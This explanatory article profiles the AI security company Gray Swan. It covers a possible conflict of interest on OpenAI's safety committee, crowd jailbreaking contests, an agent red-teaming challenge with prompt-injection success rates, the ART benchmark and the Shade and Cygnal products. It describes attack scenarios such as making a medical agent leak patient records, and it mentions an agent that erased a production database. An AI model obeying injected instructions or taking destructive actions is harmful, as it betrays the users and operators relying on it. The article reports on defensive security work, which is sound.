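The agreement with California requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not mention Gray Swan. It also describes a rule that people making safety decisions, including committee members, may consider only OpenAI's mission. That rule would forbid Kolter from favouring Gray Swan, but it does not specify when he should recuse himself.

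OpenAI keeps the details of its conflict-of-interest policy private. In a May 2026 letter that concerned Altman's investments and not Kolter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how its audit committee reviewed conflicts among directors and officers.

Kolter has no known published recusal from matters involving Gray Swan. He may have made one privately, since neither the directors' disclosure forms nor the policy is public. OpenAI has published a recusal for another member of the same committee, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher with a US government post. When he joined in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation said he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job. This protects the government's decisions from his role at OpenAI but does not restrict his work on the committee. The announcement names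 Kolter as chair and does not mention Gray Swan.

OpenAI's critics have said little about the overlap either. Not For Private Gain lists six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and Kolter is not one of them. Nathan Calvin, who co-wrote the report, defended SB 1047 for the Action Fund and later moved to Encode, another co-sponsor of the bill. He told O'Brien in 2025 that Kolter seemed "like a good choice to be running this", and was cautiously optimistic about the committee provided it could hire staff.

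## From research group to funded company

Gray Swan's *Presenting the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, published on 27 August 2024, offered the public $40,000 in bounties for breaking AI models. Winners would also get priority for jobs and internships at the company. Such contests became the base of the business because they produce the attack data that Gray Swan uses to train its products.

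### The competitions

The championship began on 7 September. According to *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, each participant got a chat window, a short list of harmful behaviours and 25 models in random order, with their names hidden. The aim was to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts.

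On 28 October the company launched the Arena, a permanent platform for these contests. Gray Swan argued that professional red teams are useful but cannot predict what the public will do to a model after release, and that a crowd competing for prizes gives a better idea of that. The next day it added OpenAI's o1 models and offered $1,000 in bounties for getting o1 to reveal the hidden reasoning it writes before answering.

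The contests first dealt with chatbots. The labs' concerns then shifted to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves, and Fredrikson said on Latent Space that Gray Swan's work for the labs shifted to agents too.

The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The prize pool was $171,800. Researchers from Gray Swan and the institute described the contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

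Participants attacked 22 models from eight developers, including some that were not yet public. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios. Each gave an agent a job, rules and simulated tools, and defined exactly what would count as breaking the rules. In one, the attacker tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Other scenarios involved prohibited content, forbidden actions or goals that conflicted with the agent's instructions. New scenarios appeared each week.

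The UK institute and its American counterpart coordinated the judging. Automated systems gave the first verdict, and the institutes' experts reviewed appeals that needed closer attention. Gray Swan announced the American institute as a co-judge only on 2 April, four days before the end.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 60,000, or about one in 30, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. The prizes came to less than ten cents per attempt. The average success rate per user session, which can include many attempts, was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when attackers addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent read.

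The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and ran it on 19 models. A single attempt per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, which supports Kolter's argument that one weakness can expose many people at once.

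### Capability and robustness

The challenge also gave the company evidence for its main commercial argument, that customers cannot rely on more capable models to resist attacks. The researchers compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks developed on other models worked against it. More capable models were slightly more robust on average, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. Extra reasoning before an answer made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

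Kolter told Latent Space that models have become harder to jailbreak only because developers trained them to resist, and that making a model bigger does not have this effect. He suggested that even the slight trend in the data towards stronger models being more robust is hard to interpret, because developers also put more safety work into those models. If robustness needs its own training, as he argues, a business worried about attacks cannot simply wait for a more capable model. Gray Swan offers a separate, much smaller model that specialises in spotting attacks and broken rules.

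The evidence supports only part of this argument. It shows that someone has to work on robustness, but that could be the lab that built the model. Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust in the challenge, which suggests that a developer's own work can make a considerable difference. The challenge also compared models with each other, so it cannot show whether a separate filter would have stopped more attacks.

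### How the business fits together

AI labs sponsor competitions to find out how their models fail. Gray Swan uses the attacks from these competitions to train two models: Shade, which attacks AI systems, and Cygnal, which protects them. Labs and other businesses then pay Gray Swan for tests and protection.

Training Shade requires human data because ordinary frontier models are poor at red teaming. Kolter said their safety training often makes them refuse to attack another model, and that making them larger does not make them good at it. A developer has to train a specialized model on examples from skilled people. Kolter said Shade had become better than human red teamers at breaking models. Fredrikson qualified this, saying that Shade finds more weaknesses than people do in a fixed time on a particular set of tasks but is not yet superhuman in general. In one project, the company collected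 records of people using OpenClaw, an agent that users connect to their own accounts and devices, and Shade found a way to break the agent in every case.

Customers can run Shade before they release a product and again whenever they change it. They can also hire people to attack the product. Most businesses do not want the public attacking an unfinished agent, so Gray Swan runs private arenas with perhaps 20 contestants picked from its public arena. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers labs transcripts and severity ratings they can cite when they release a model.

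Cygnal checks what passes between the user and the model, and between the model and its tools. According to LiteLLM's developer guide, *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, Cygnal gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that a breach of the customer's policy is more likely. It also indicates which rules may have been broken. The customer's software can then block the request or just record it.

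Customers write the policies in ordinary language. A company might forbid certain employees from reaching a particular database through an agent. Kolter said Cygnal is most useful for rules that are specific to one business but too loose to write as fixed code. Fredrikson added that what an agent is about to do matters more than what it has read. A customer does not want a coding agent to abandon three hours of work because it came across a malicious web page, but does want to stop it from sending a secret key to a stranger.

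Kolter said Cygnal worked well for coding agents with few add-ons, but acknowledged that it could not yet secure everything OpenClaw can do. He also said customers still needed ordinary security measures, such as isolating the agent and restricting its access. On its home page, however, Gray Swan claims the highest block rate, lowest false positive rate and lowest latency on the market, without giving figures.

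Gray Swan sells both the test, Shade, and the remedy, Cygnal. This creates an awkward incentive, since every weakness Shade finds is a reason to buy Cygnal. Kolter described a possible arrangement with insurers in which, if a business were too risky to insure, Shade could measure the risk and Cygnal could reduce it. He said this was still hypothetical and that Gray Swan should not be the only supplier. A second supplier would also be useful for a technical reason. Gray Swan trains both products on attacks from the same competitions, so Cygnal may do better against Shade than against an attacker with new ideas.

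### From Cygnet to Cygnal

The company's approach to protection had changed greatly since the launch. Cygnet, its hardened model from 2024, had defences trained into it, so customers had to use that model to get them. Cygnal works alongside the customer's existing model. This makes it much easier to sell to businesses that use closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which they cannot retrain and will probably replace within months.

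Cygnal is also a change of position for the founders, who had criticised filters in the circuit breakers paper. Kolter responded in 2026 that Cygnal works well because Gray Swan can train it on the company's red-teaming data.

No known announcement explains what happened to Cygnet. By June 2026, Gray Swan's web page *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* was advertising Cygnal, though the page's address still contained Cygnet's name. The Cygnal filter has evidently replaced the Cygnet model on the website, but the company may still use Cygnet internally or supply it privately.

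Gray Swan still offers hardening as a service to developers of open models, using training based on circuit breakers. It says the training makes safety much harder to remove afterwards and barely reduces capability. The tests by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues and by Wertheizer and colleagues cast doubt on both claims. The commercial version may be better than the published method, but the company's description of the service includes no test results.

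### New executives and the Series A

On 8 January 2026 Gray Swan announced that it had hired Rob Jenks as chief strategy officer. He came from the cybersecurity company Tanium, where he was senior vice president of strategy and innovation (Link, 2026, *Gray Swan Appoints Rob Jenks as Chief Strategy Officer*). He had previously worked at C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, and holds a doctorate in physics from Harvard. His experience was in selling to large companies, the market Gray Swan wanted to enter. The leadership team also includes Spencer Whitman, the chief product officer.

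On 28 May 2026 the company announced a $40 million Series A, typically a start-up's first large round of venture capital. According to Link, Wing Venture Capital and Madrona led the round jointly. The other new investors were Obvious Ventures, Snowflake Ventures, Hudson River Trading and Samsung Next. Kolter said the main purpose of the round was to sell many more businesses the technology that Gray Swan had developed with the labs and its early corporate customers.

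Fredrikson thought that in the months before the June interview, more customers had come to Gray Swan before releasing an agent. Earlier customers had often come only after releasing one, running into trouble and failing to fix it by rewriting the agent's instructions.

Gray Swan had raised money before. The announcement describes another participant, Magarac Venture Partners, as an existing investor. Neither the announcement nor the two lead investors' posts give the company's valuation or the size or date of any earlier funding.

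Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* reports that Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, had grown more than tenfold in two quarters. Madrona does not give the starting figure, so growth from $100,000 to just over $1 million would fit that description. Link reports more than 20 customers, counting both labs and other businesses.

Some of the praise in these documents comes from interested parties. The security chief of Snowflake, a data company, endorses Gray Swan in the funding announcement, but Snowflake invested in Gray Swan through its venture arm and offers Cygnal on its platform. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* presents Kolter's position on OpenAI's safety committee as one of the company's strengths, although that position also raises the question of a conflict of interest.

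The size of the Arena community is uncertain too. In the same month, the company's website listed more than 15,000 red teamers on some pages and more than 23,000 on others. Fredrikson used the lower figure for people on the Arena's chat server and said that not all of them entered every competition. In its rules for a small contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2025, Gray Swan said it had already awarded participants more than $300,000 in prizes.

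Carnegie Mellon University's *News Archives 2026* (2026) lists Gray Swan's move to a larger office in Pittsburgh's Bakery Square on 21 August.

### Work for the frontier labs

Gray Swan's strongest selling point is its work for the labs. Its funding announcement is headed "The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab". In the announcement, Link says that 11 recent system cards cite the company, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its capabilities and safety tests. Madrona also lists Amazon and Google DeepMind as customers. Neither the announcement nor Madrona mentions xAI, although its models were in the 2025 challenge, so the headline's accuracy depends on which labs count as major.

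Gray Swan claims on the page advertising Cygnal that "all model system cards" cite the company. Labs differ in how they use its tests. In a comparison of how labs tested for prompt injection in spring 2026, VentureBeat lists ART and Shade for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but an internal evaluation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of its 2026 models, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. An outside benchmark lets a lab compare successive models on a test it did not write. Fredrikson said that in an earlier test, of Mythos Preview, Anthropic wanted to know how well the model would keep to its original task when it worked as a coding agent.

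In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In a separate test of web-browsing agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

Fredrikson had warned in June that the low rates for Mythos applied to one coding environment and would be much higher for agents that operate a computer. The browser result suggests that this gap soon narrowed, at least for Anthropic's own software. An earlier Arena competition had also suggested that some models could resist attacks in a browser. Contestants could try to trick a person doing browser tasks or hijack an AI agent doing the same tasks. Skilled attackers fooled the people 60% to 70% of the time, but found only a handful of successful attacks on the two or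 so most robust models.

This progress weakens the case for buying separate protection against prompt injection, at least for businesses that use the most robust models, but others use cheaper or less robust ones. Even the best model does not come with a particular company's rules built in, and some of the failures that brought customers to Gray Swan involved no attacker. Fredrikson gave the example of an agent that erased a production database.
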